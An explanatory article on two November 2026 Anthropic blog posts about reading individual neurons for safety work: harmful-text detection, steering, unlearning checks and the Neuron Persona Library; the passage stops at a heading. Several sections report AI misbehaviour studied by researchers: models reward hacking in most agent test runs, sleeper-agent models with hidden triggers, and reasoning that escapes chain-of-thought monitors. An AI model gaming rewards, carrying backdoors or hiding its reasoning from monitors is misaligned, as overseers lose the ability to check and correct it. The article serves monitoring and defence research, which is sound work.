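# Using individual neurons for AI safety tasks: the November 2026 experiments of Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap

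## What a neuron is and how it can be read

On November 23, 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published two posts on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The posts belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what goes on inside a model, and concern neurons, the small units inside a language model that each compute a single number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* argues that neurons are easier to read than much of the field thought when it gave up on them as too muddled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes the results of using neurons for safety work.

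Shone and Dunlap tried four tasks. The first two were detecting harmful text and steering a model, which means changing its behavior by editing its internal state while it runs. They also looked for hidden behaviors put into a model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Finally, they checked whether "unlearning", training meant to make a model lose hazardous knowledge, removes that knowledge or only keeps it out of the answers. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds people to do AI safety research. All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect or change the numbers inside.

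Much of the appeal of neurons is that they are already part of the model. The usual tools for these jobs must be trained separately, often on examples that people have labeled.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (or feed-forward) part, which works on each token separately. Both parts read the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score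 for every token in its vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next.

A neuron is one hidden unit in the MLP. In Llama and most other recent models it has a gated form with the name SwiGLU, and three fixed vectors from training define it: gate weights g, input weights u and an output vector w. Write x for the residual stream of a token, after a rescaling step that keeps its size in bounds. The neuron computes one number, its activation a:

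a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. The SiLU function works as a soft gate. It returns nearly z when z is large and positive, nearly zero when z is large and negative, and never less than about −0.28.

Take a toy residual stream of only three numbers, and a neuron with g = (1, 1, 0), u = (1, 0, −1) and w = (0.1, 0, −0.2). On three different tokens it behaves like this:

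| x | g · x | SiLU(g · x) | u · x | activation a | added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (0.57, 0, −1.14) |
| (2, 1, 4) | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | (−0.57, 0, 1.14) |
| (−3, −1, −5) | −4 | −0.07 | 2 | −0.14 | (−0.01, 0, 0.03) |

On the third token the gate is shut, and the neuron contributes almost nothing. On the first two the gate is equally open, but u · x has opposite signs, so the neuron pushes the stream along w in one case and along −w in the other. A negative activation therefore affects the stream as much as a positive one of the same size. Anyone who looks only at the passages where a neuron's activation is high and positive can miss half of its effects, or all of them.

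The vector w is the same for every token, and only its multiplier, a, changes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds this fixed vector with a strength and sign that depend on the context. To read a neuron, one has to find out both what makes the multiplier large and what adding w (or −w) does to the model's output.

Llama has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. A Chinese press account of the two posts, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives about 460,000 for a single tested model.

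### Why the field moved to other tools

Researchers looked at neurons first. Early studies found that many neurons closely matched recognizable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But researchers kept finding neurons that didn't match a single concept. The best known, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, an example that 凤凰网 repeats.

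This is called polysemanticity, and the leading explanation for it was superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are active on any one token, a network can give each concept its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has neurons, despite the slight overlap. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two words as synonyms. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, since a network could also store its concepts at exact right angles to one another but along directions that do not match individual neurons.

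If superposition is the cause, reading neurons one by one won't work, and it makes sense to untangle them first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for this. An SAE is a second network that takes a vector from inside the model, expands it into a much longer list of features, and is trained to rebuild the original vector from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once, so each vector is rebuilt as a sum of a few features. In 2023, Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were much easier to label than the neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* called the unreadability of individual neurons "a serious roadblock" and presented features as the way around it.

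Probes and steering vectors are two simpler tools that were developed alongside SAEs. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. Training it requires labeled examples of text with and without the property. A steering vector is a direction v that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change the model's behavior, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Experimenters often compute v by averaging the model's activations over examples that show a behavior and subtracting the average over examples that do not, which also requires labeled examples.

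Shone and Dunlap list two other complaints from the research literature besides polysemanticity. First, representations appear to change from one layer to the next. If so, the same vector could mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 25, and neurons in different layers would be hard to compare. Second, some computations, such as recalling facts, appear to be spread over many neurons, in which case even a readable neuron would be only a small part of such a computation.

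### Turning a vector into words

An output vector is a list of numbers, 4,096 in Llama, that people can't read directly. To interpret it, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The idea is to measure what a vector inside the model tends to do to the words that come out. Suppose someone nudges the residual stream h at layer ℓ on token t by a tiny amount. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream on that token and on the tokens after it. For a small enough nudge the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records the relation. On a single prompt this matrix mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever use the model is making of it just then. The method therefore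 averages over positions and over a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. For a neuron, the input vector is w when the activation is positive and −w when it is negative. The scores flip sign when the input does, at least with the kind of rescaling that Llama uses, so −w gives the same ranking as w in reverse. If a neuron acts through negative activations, the tokens that show its meaning are therefore at the bottom of the list for w.

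There is good evidence that the readouts reflect causes, not just correlations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the July paper, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left everything else the same, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

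An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the unembedding matrix directly, as though every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. The two lenses agree closely in the final layers but differ in earlier ones, where the J-lens recovers sensible words and the logit lens often does not. A third method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's final output. According to the *Verbalizable Representations* paper, it tends to show the final answer at earlier layers and so misses intermediate steps such as the spider.

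Any method built on the J-lens inherits its weaknesses. The lens reads out single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name shows up only indirectly. In roughly the first third of a model, its readouts are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the problem to token positions whose very noisy gradients corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards the groups of activations that produce poor readouts. A more basic limit is that much of what a model computes doesn't correspond to any word. In the July paper, a handful of J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. That figure is for whole residual-stream vectors, and it may be higher or lower for single neurons. Still, a list of words can describe an output vector correctly and leave out much of what the vector does.

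### The three objections, looked at from the output side

Shone and Dunlap think earlier researchers went wrong by asking mainly what makes a neuron fire. Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it makes the token "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like the cat-and-car neuron, responding to two unrelated topics. The sign matters here because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. The existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

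In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That rate is strikingly low, but it covers only what a neuron adds on one occasion. The John neuron counts as contributing a single concept even though it responds to unrelated inputs. A neuron with one meaning for w and a different meaning for −w would presumably count the same way, since it can add only one of them on any given token. A J-lens readout could also easily miss a second effect that no single word expresses. The older observation that a neuron's inputs can be mixed therefore still holds, and it matters in practice. A neuron that responds to both hacking tools and Bible passages would make a poor alarm for hacking tools, however clear its output.

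On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap report in their first post that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They added neurons' outputs at other layers, and according to 凤凰网, most still raised the probability of words for the original concept. This can be true even though the J-lens needs a different matrix for every layer because representations change between layers. The finding covers most layers, not all, and an output can keep roughly the same meaning without having identical coordinates. Each layer also adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a vector from an early layer reaches the end partly intact. The result is useful for the safety tests because experimenters can compare or combine neurons from different layers without first translating between them.

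The third objection still largely holds. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts by switching off neurons until the model got the fact wrong. For 15 of them, 凤凰网 reports, this took between 44 and 273 neurons. That is only 0.01% to 0.06% of the neurons in a model of Llama's size, but far more than if each fact had its own neuron. The probability of the first token of the right answer fell step by step as they switched off more neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model reaches its answer.

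In one case, disturbing the neurons relevant to the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* led the model to name Jorge Luis Borges, another major Latin American writer, instead. One would expect this kind of answer if some of the clues were gone and the rest remained. The first post suggests that some hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make, may arise in the same way, though this is a conjecture from a small number of facts. The case also bears directly on unlearning. If a fact rests on dozens of neurons and each is also used for other facts, as the John neuron is used for both hackers and evangelists, then it will be hard to delete one dangerous fact without damaging others.

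Other groups reached similar views in the same year. For instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

### Choosing neurons for the safety tests

Shone and Dunlap have to find the few neurons relevant to a given topic among some 459,000 candidates. They use three kinds of evidence about each neuron. The first is its top-activating passages, the stretches of text on which it fires most strongly. The second is an automated description, a short English summary of when it fires. The third is the J-lens readout of its output vector, the only one of the three that concerns the neuron's effect rather than what activates it.

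The descriptions come from earlier work at Transluce, a research laboratory. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the model that wrote them. That model has 8 billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run, and on automated measures its descriptions are about as good as those of a human expert. But Shone and Dunlap cite older findings that automated explanations often fit their neurons poorly, and that the explanation can change when the collection of texts changes. The John neuron's description, for example, leaves out the main thing, so an experimenter could find the neuron by searching the J-lens readouts for "John" but not by searching the descriptions.

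There are two ways to choose neurons from this evidence. The simpler one is a similarity search, which turns texts into vectors and returns the entries closest to a query, such as the name of the topic. The other is to give the evidence to an agent, here a copy of Claude that works through it by itself and picks neurons that seem to fit. The agent can weigh the kinds of evidence against each other, and could for example reject a neuron whose description sounds right but which fires most strongly on passages about something else. The search is cheaper and easier to repeat exactly. Evidence about what makes a neuron fire matters most for a detector, while evidence about what the neuron adds matters most for a steering vector. In the work on fine-tuned models, the experimenter can also start by comparing every neuron with the same neuron in the base version, the model before fine-tuning, to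 see what has changed.

Shone and Dunlap present all this as needing no additional training or labels. That is true of the neurons, which are already part of the model and can be obtained without collecting examples of harmful text. Reading them, however, takes preparation. Choi and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to write the descriptions, the J-lens needs a pass over a thousand prompts for each new model, and the agent is itself a large, expensively trained language model. Most of this work is done only once per model, and the same descriptions and readouts can then be used to look up any topic, whereas a probe needs new labels for each new property it is meant to detect.

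## Detecting harmful text without labeled examples

The most direct use of a neuron in safety work is to detect a certain kind of text. Suppose a company wants to know when people ask its model for help writing phishing emails, which trick their readers into giving up passwords. Normally it would collect several thousand messages, pay people to mark the phishing requests, and train a classifier on them. Shone and Dunlap instead start from a description of the harm. They choose neurons that seem to match it and use their activations as a score, where a high score means a text is probably harmful. They call this a zero-shot detector, where "zero-shot" means that the method gets no examples of the task beforehand.

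In the open-weight models Shone and Dunlap tested, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Keyword search flags any text that contains words from a list. Similarity search flags the texts closest in meaning to a description of the harm. Neither needs labels, so they are the natural alternatives to neurons. Comparing neurons with the trained classifiers shows how much performance is lost by going without labels.

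### From a description to a score

After a Claude agent or a similarity search picks the neurons, the detector has to account for the sign of each neuron's activations. For example, the John neuron acts through negative activations, so a detector for the name "John" would have to count its large negative values and ignore its positive ones.

Each neuron then produces one number per token, but the detector uses one number for the whole text. Two common methods are to take the largest value or the average. The table shows an invented example with two neurons, one for impersonation and one for bank accounts, on four words of a phishing request. The second neuron represents bank accounts with negative activations, so the table shows its activations with the sign flipped.

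| | posing | as | her | bank | largest | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| impersonation neuron | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bank neuron (flipped) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Adding the two neurons' values gives a score of 5.0 with the largest values and 1.6 with the averages. If the same four words appear in a 400-token letter, and both neurons stay at zero on the rest, the first score is still 5.0 but the second drops to 0.016. The largest value is therefore better at catching a short harmful passage in a long text. It is also more likely to raise a false alarm, because a long text gives every neuron more chances to fire on something irrelevant. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that classifiers built on the largest values of SAE features beat classifiers built on raw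 activations.

Simple addition also gives too much weight to neurons with large activations. If one neuron often reaches 10 and another rarely passes 0.5, the first determines nearly all of the total. Dividing each neuron's activation by its typical spread on ordinary text fixes this without labels. Using several neurons also helps when a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. A passage from the Gospels may activate the John neuron in a detector for hacking tools, but it is unlikely to activate nine other neurons chosen for the same topic.

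The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. One can do this without any harmful examples by running the detector on a large sample of ordinary traffic and choosing the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. Measuring how many harmful texts the detector catches still requires labeled texts. A company facing a wholly new harm could therefore build such a detector in an afternoon, but it wouldn't know whether the detector works until it had labeled texts to test it on.

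### How to score a detector

Researchers often compare detectors by how well they rank texts, which avoids choosing a threshold. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless text in which the harmful text gets the higher score. Suppose three harmful texts score 4, 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the exception is the harmful text that scores 1 paired with the harmless text that scores 2. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

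A threshold of 2.5 would catch two of the three harmful texts here with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch all three but also flag one of the two harmless texts. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so AUC alone is not enough to decide whether a detector is good enough to use.

How useful a detector is depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. A small loss of accuracy on a benchmark can therefore mean thousands of extra messages to check.

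### What the labels buy

As expected, neurons beat keywords. A keyword list treats "kill" the same in a threat and in a question about closing a frozen program. By the middle layers of a model, attention has brought in information from the surrounding words, so a neuron there can fire on the threat but not on the question.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared trained probes on model activations with classifiers that used only the text. One test used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in which alarming words occur in both groups. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, about the same as guessing. Probes on the activations of four models reached 0.878 to 0.931.

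Much of that lead disappeared on a second set, OR-Bench, whose prompts other researchers created with a different method. With the same XSTest training, the text classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840. For one of the four models, the probe's lead was only 0.03, within the margin of error. The probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic would presumably be much lower. Still, these errors show that even trained probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

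Neurons chosen from a description would probably lose less in such a move, because nobody fitted them to XSTest. But they are probably no better at handling harmless prompts that sound harmful. A neuron for explosives may well fire on a question about clearing landmines. Training can correct for this by giving each activation its own weight, including negative weights for signs that a prompt is harmless, such as the vocabulary of a history lesson. Without labeled examples of such prompts, it is hard to know which neurons should have negative weights, or how large those weights should be.

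Some trained detectors are easier to beat than others. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier had 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% of the model's size. It was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged) and has a maximum of 100. It scored 99.1 on WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, but only 82.7 on BeaverTails, a set of labeled questions and answers. On BeaverTails, about one in six flagged texts was harmless, and the classifier missed nearly one in five harmful texts. Three separate guard models, each with 7 billion parameters (more than 500 times as many), scored between 84.4 and 89.9 on BeaverTails.

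Some of the difference between datasets may come from the labels themselves. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for self-harm scored 0.12 to 0.17 higher in AUC on one dataset than on another, and linked the gap to labeling quality and the make-up of the texts. A classifier trained on one part of a dataset and tested on the rest learns the labelers' idea of harm, including their odd decisions in borderline cases. A zero-shot detector has only a description of the harm, so it loses points wherever the labelers understood the harm differently. Some of the trained classifiers' advantage over neurons may therefore come from matching the labelers' judgments rather than from detecting harm better.

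### Safety neurons chosen with labels

The idea of a detector made of neurons predates these experiments. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified "safety neurons", about 5% of the neurons in the models it covered. Overwriting the activations of these neurons alone restored more than 90% of a model's safety performance on tests with hostile prompts, without affecting its general ability. The researchers also used their findings to detect unsafe outputs before the model generated them.

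In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons, too many for a person to read one by one. The same work found that the neurons that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness, but that the two require different activation patterns in the same neurons. If so, a single neuron's firing can be poor evidence of harm even when that neuron matters for safety, and a detector has to use the combined activations of several neurons.

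More recent work still uses the term "safety neurons" but relies more heavily on labels. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), uses seven public safety datasets. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, ranked the layer's units by the size of their weights, and kept the smallest set that made up a fixed share of the total. A second trained network turns the activations of these units into a score. SIREN's units are chosen because they helped predict the labels, whatever they may represent. Shone and Dunlap select neurons for their apparent meaning, so they don't need labels, but they can't tell from the selection alone how well a neuron separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

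### When a weaker detector is worth having

A zero-shot detector is most useful for a harm that has only just appeared. When a new kind of fraud starts to spread, people may be able to describe it clearly on the first day but need weeks to gather a useful collection of examples. Even a detector with many false alarms could help in the meantime, and people could label the texts it flags and train a proper classifier on them. Gathering examples takes longer when the harm stays rare or involves material that few people may lawfully collect.

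Labeled examples have become easier to get, however, which weakens the argument. A language model can write hundreds of them in minutes, and sometimes a handful is enough. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes for models trained to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appeared. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behavior, yet the probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model would misbehave. Because the researchers trained this behavior into the models deliberately, it may have been easier to detect than a flaw that arises by accident. Even so, when labels are scarce, a few pairs like these are worth trying before turning to neurons.

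The other advantage is readability. When a detector made of ten neurons flags a text, a person can see which neurons fired and on which words, and can remove one that keeps firing on Bible passages. This is much harder with a probe that has 4,096 weights. Security researchers also want readable detectors. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a method called GAVEL breaks activations into "cognitive elements" such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them into logical rules that detect threats such as phishing. Its developers want an open collection of these rules, like the ones security teams already share for spotting malware. Neurons with reliable descriptions could in principle serve as elements of such rules.

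For a well-known harm with many examples, there is little reason to accept the weaker detector. It doesn't save compute, because a probe also uses activations that the model computes anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on a model's activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra compute. In January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind described probes ready for everyday use, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*. In both designs, probes screen all traffic and pass what they flag to a larger classifier. In the example of the million messages, the larger classifier would examine only about 10,000. With a weaker first stage, it would have to examine more messages, or the system would miss more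 harmful ones.

### Watching the model itself

Companies also want to monitor what their models do, but the text is less helpful for this. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution when it was told to solve the problem. Goodfire ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs.

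Goodfire found a direction in the models' activations that accompanies the behavior, using the standard method of subtracting one average from another on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. People interpret neurons from the same kind of evidence, so a trained direction can be interpreted too. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a second language model misses when it reads the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

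Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term attempt to understand models fully toward work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to build monitors that inspect activations directly.

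Labeled examples are hardest to get for monitoring a model's own conduct, because nobody can mark the harmful sentence in reasoning that the model never wrote down. This would seem to favor neurons, since using them requires only a description. But monitoring conduct is harder than detecting harmful text, where the harm is in the words. A neuron that responds most strongly to passages about cheating may fire just as readily when a model reads an article about cheating as when it cheats, and a monitor has to distinguish the two.

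## Steering a model's behavior with neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. Neurons do less well at detection, where classifiers trained on labeled examples usually beat them. A neuron that fires both when a model cheats and when it reads about cheating makes a poor monitor, but it may still be useful for steering, because steering depends on the vector the neuron adds, and an experimenter can add that vector whether or not the neuron fires.

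Labels may matter less here because many different vectors can push a model toward the same behavior. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared two kinds of vectors for making a model imitate an author's style, one constructed by hand and the other predicted by a trained network. The two kinds were about equally long but nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If many directions work, some neurons' output vectors could well be among them, even though nobody fitted those vectors to the behavior.

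### Adding an output vector by hand

In normal use, a neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, and its activation a depends on the context. For steering, the experimenter adds the same vector w with a coefficient c of their own choosing:

h ← h + c × w

Here h is the residual stream after some layer. The neuron also still makes its usual contribution. A positive c pushes along w and a negative c pushes along −w. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so getting more "John" requires a negative c. The layer probably matters less, since Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

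One reason to expect steering with a neuron's vector w to work is that the later layers developed alongside w during training and already respond to it. A vector computed from labeled examples can also capture incidental features of those examples. If the polite replies are also longer than the rude ones, subtracting the averages gives a direction that mixes politeness with length. A neuron's vector avoids this problem but may have side effects of its own.

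A constant push loses the neuron's gate, so adding the John vector on every token makes "John" more likely even in a cake recipe. An example from November 2026 suggests that timing matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the math performance of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its MLP output weights so that it got stuck in loops less often. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended linearly on the current activations. They then trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength, which could make the edit work even better. A neuron already has weights that set its strength in a similar way, but training shaped them for the model's own computation, so the gate may be shut when the experimenter wants a push.

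### Choosing the strength

A given value of c can be a slight nudge for one neuron and an overwhelming push for another, because output vectors differ in length and so do residual streams at different layers. Experimenters can correct for both:

c = ± α × r / ‖w‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, ‖w‖ is the length of the output vector, and α is the length of the push as a fraction of r. For example, if r = 40 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, then α = 0.5 gives c = 40 and a push of length 20.

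A stronger push usually has a larger effect, but it also crowds out other information. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. If the push makes the vector longer, the rescaling shrinks everything in it, including the information about the user's question and the sentence in progress. When w is at a right angle to the stream, the original content shrinks to 1/√(1 + α²) of its usual size, and the push ends up at α/√(1 + α²):

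| α | original content | push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

When α is above 1, the push is larger than everything else in the stream, so it isn't surprising that models often repeat themselves or produce nonsense. The author-style vectors in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* were 18% to 36% as long as the activations they changed. By the same formula, adding them would leave the original content at 94% to 98% of its usual size.

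Changing the steering strength α can change which behavior a vector produces, as well as how strong the effect is. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he used. In a second experiment, each of two vectors steered toward its own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, and ordinary neurons may be more predictable. Still, someone who has tested a neuron at one strength should test it again before using another strength or adding its vector to another neuron's.

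### What neurons have to match

Matching "trained methods" is more impressive for some methods than for others. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common ones. The simplest, activation addition, records the model's activations at one layer on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one from the other. The difference-of-means method subtracts average activations over many examples instead. A third method computes the differences for many pairs and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Experimenters can also steer with SAE features, though these have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

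Hewitt argues that vectors optimized by gradient descent, the same process that trains the model, steer better than differences of means and degrade the text less. Matching these vectors would therefore be a stronger result for neurons than matching differences of means.

Neurons also save less work in steering than in detection, because activation addition needs only two prompts, while a good classifier may need thousands of labeled texts. The stronger argument for neurons is that an experimenter can look up what a vector is likely to do before using it. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't require an SAE. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, intervened directly on the neurons of a small model, Gemma-2-2B. It found that a sparse set of features helped but was not strictly necessary for limited forms of causal interpretation.

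### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, shows how much a single output vector can change a model's behavior. Its creators took Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, and pushed each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, it answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. When they pushed neuron 271 in layer 7 up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus."

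Shone and Dunlap set the coefficient with the formula above, using the median length of the residual stream over the prompt's tokens as r. They started with an α of 1.25 and, if the reply was incoherent, tried 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, keeping the highest value that gave a coherent reply. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories and rated each for weirdness and coherence.

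In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. The creators collected 1,891,603 replies in all, about a million more than the number of pushes, because they retried pushes that produced incoherent text. Each push allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at full strength.

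The smallpox reply is strong evidence that this vector has a specific effect, but the question makes such effects unusually easy to produce because almost any noun can complete "I am a". A vector that only made the word "smallpox" more likely could give the same answer without changing how the model treats people or dangerous requests. The pushes were also very large, with even the weakest half as long as the whole residual stream. That is probably far more than a single neuron contributes in ordinary use, so the library shows more about what these vectors can do at high strength than about what the neurons normally do.

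The creators list further limits. They used only one prompt, and a neuron may have a different effect on others. No human has checked Claude Haiku's labels. When neurons are pushed strongly, about a third of the replies change if only the batch (the group of prompts processed together) changes. Changing the batch normally causes only tiny rounding differences, so many of the replies must have been close to changing already. Clear personas were more stable. When the creators reran 580 of them in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced.

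### Picking the right neuron

With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, an experimenter can easily find one that looks effective by luck. Suppose that 50 neurons each make a model write formally on 60% of prompts in the long run. If the experimenter tests each neuron on 20 prompts and reports only the best, that neuron will typically succeed on about 17 of the 20, or 85%. On new prompts, it would succeed about 60% of the time. The experimenter can avoid this error by choosing the neuron on one set of prompts and measuring its performance on another.

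Shone and Dunlap choose neurons from their descriptions, top-activating passages and J-lens readouts. This does not by itself inflate the steering results, because the choice doesn't use them. The results would be inflated if someone tested a shortlist of neurons and reported the best one's results on the same prompts. Trained methods carry the same risk. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually compute a difference of means at many layers and token positions, and that some then choose the vector that produces the strongest or most interpretable behavior. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of attempts.

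Descriptions can also lead to the wrong candidate. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", the words that three features promoted most suggested that all three might be about blue. But for one of them, neither the passages that activated it most nor its later effects were specific to blue. These were learned features rather than neurons, but an agent that chooses neurons from short descriptions could make the same mistake.

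Some behaviors are hard to find through words. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) ran the J-lens in reverse, starting from a few words related to a behavior and working back to a vector that would promote them. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this worked very well for simple behaviors such as writing in capitals, but the vectors were brittle for complex behaviors that a few words can't express clearly. A search through J-lens readouts would probably have the same problem. It is easy to look for a neuron that promotes "John", but less obvious which words to look for to stop a model from flattering its users.

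### Random directions and written answers

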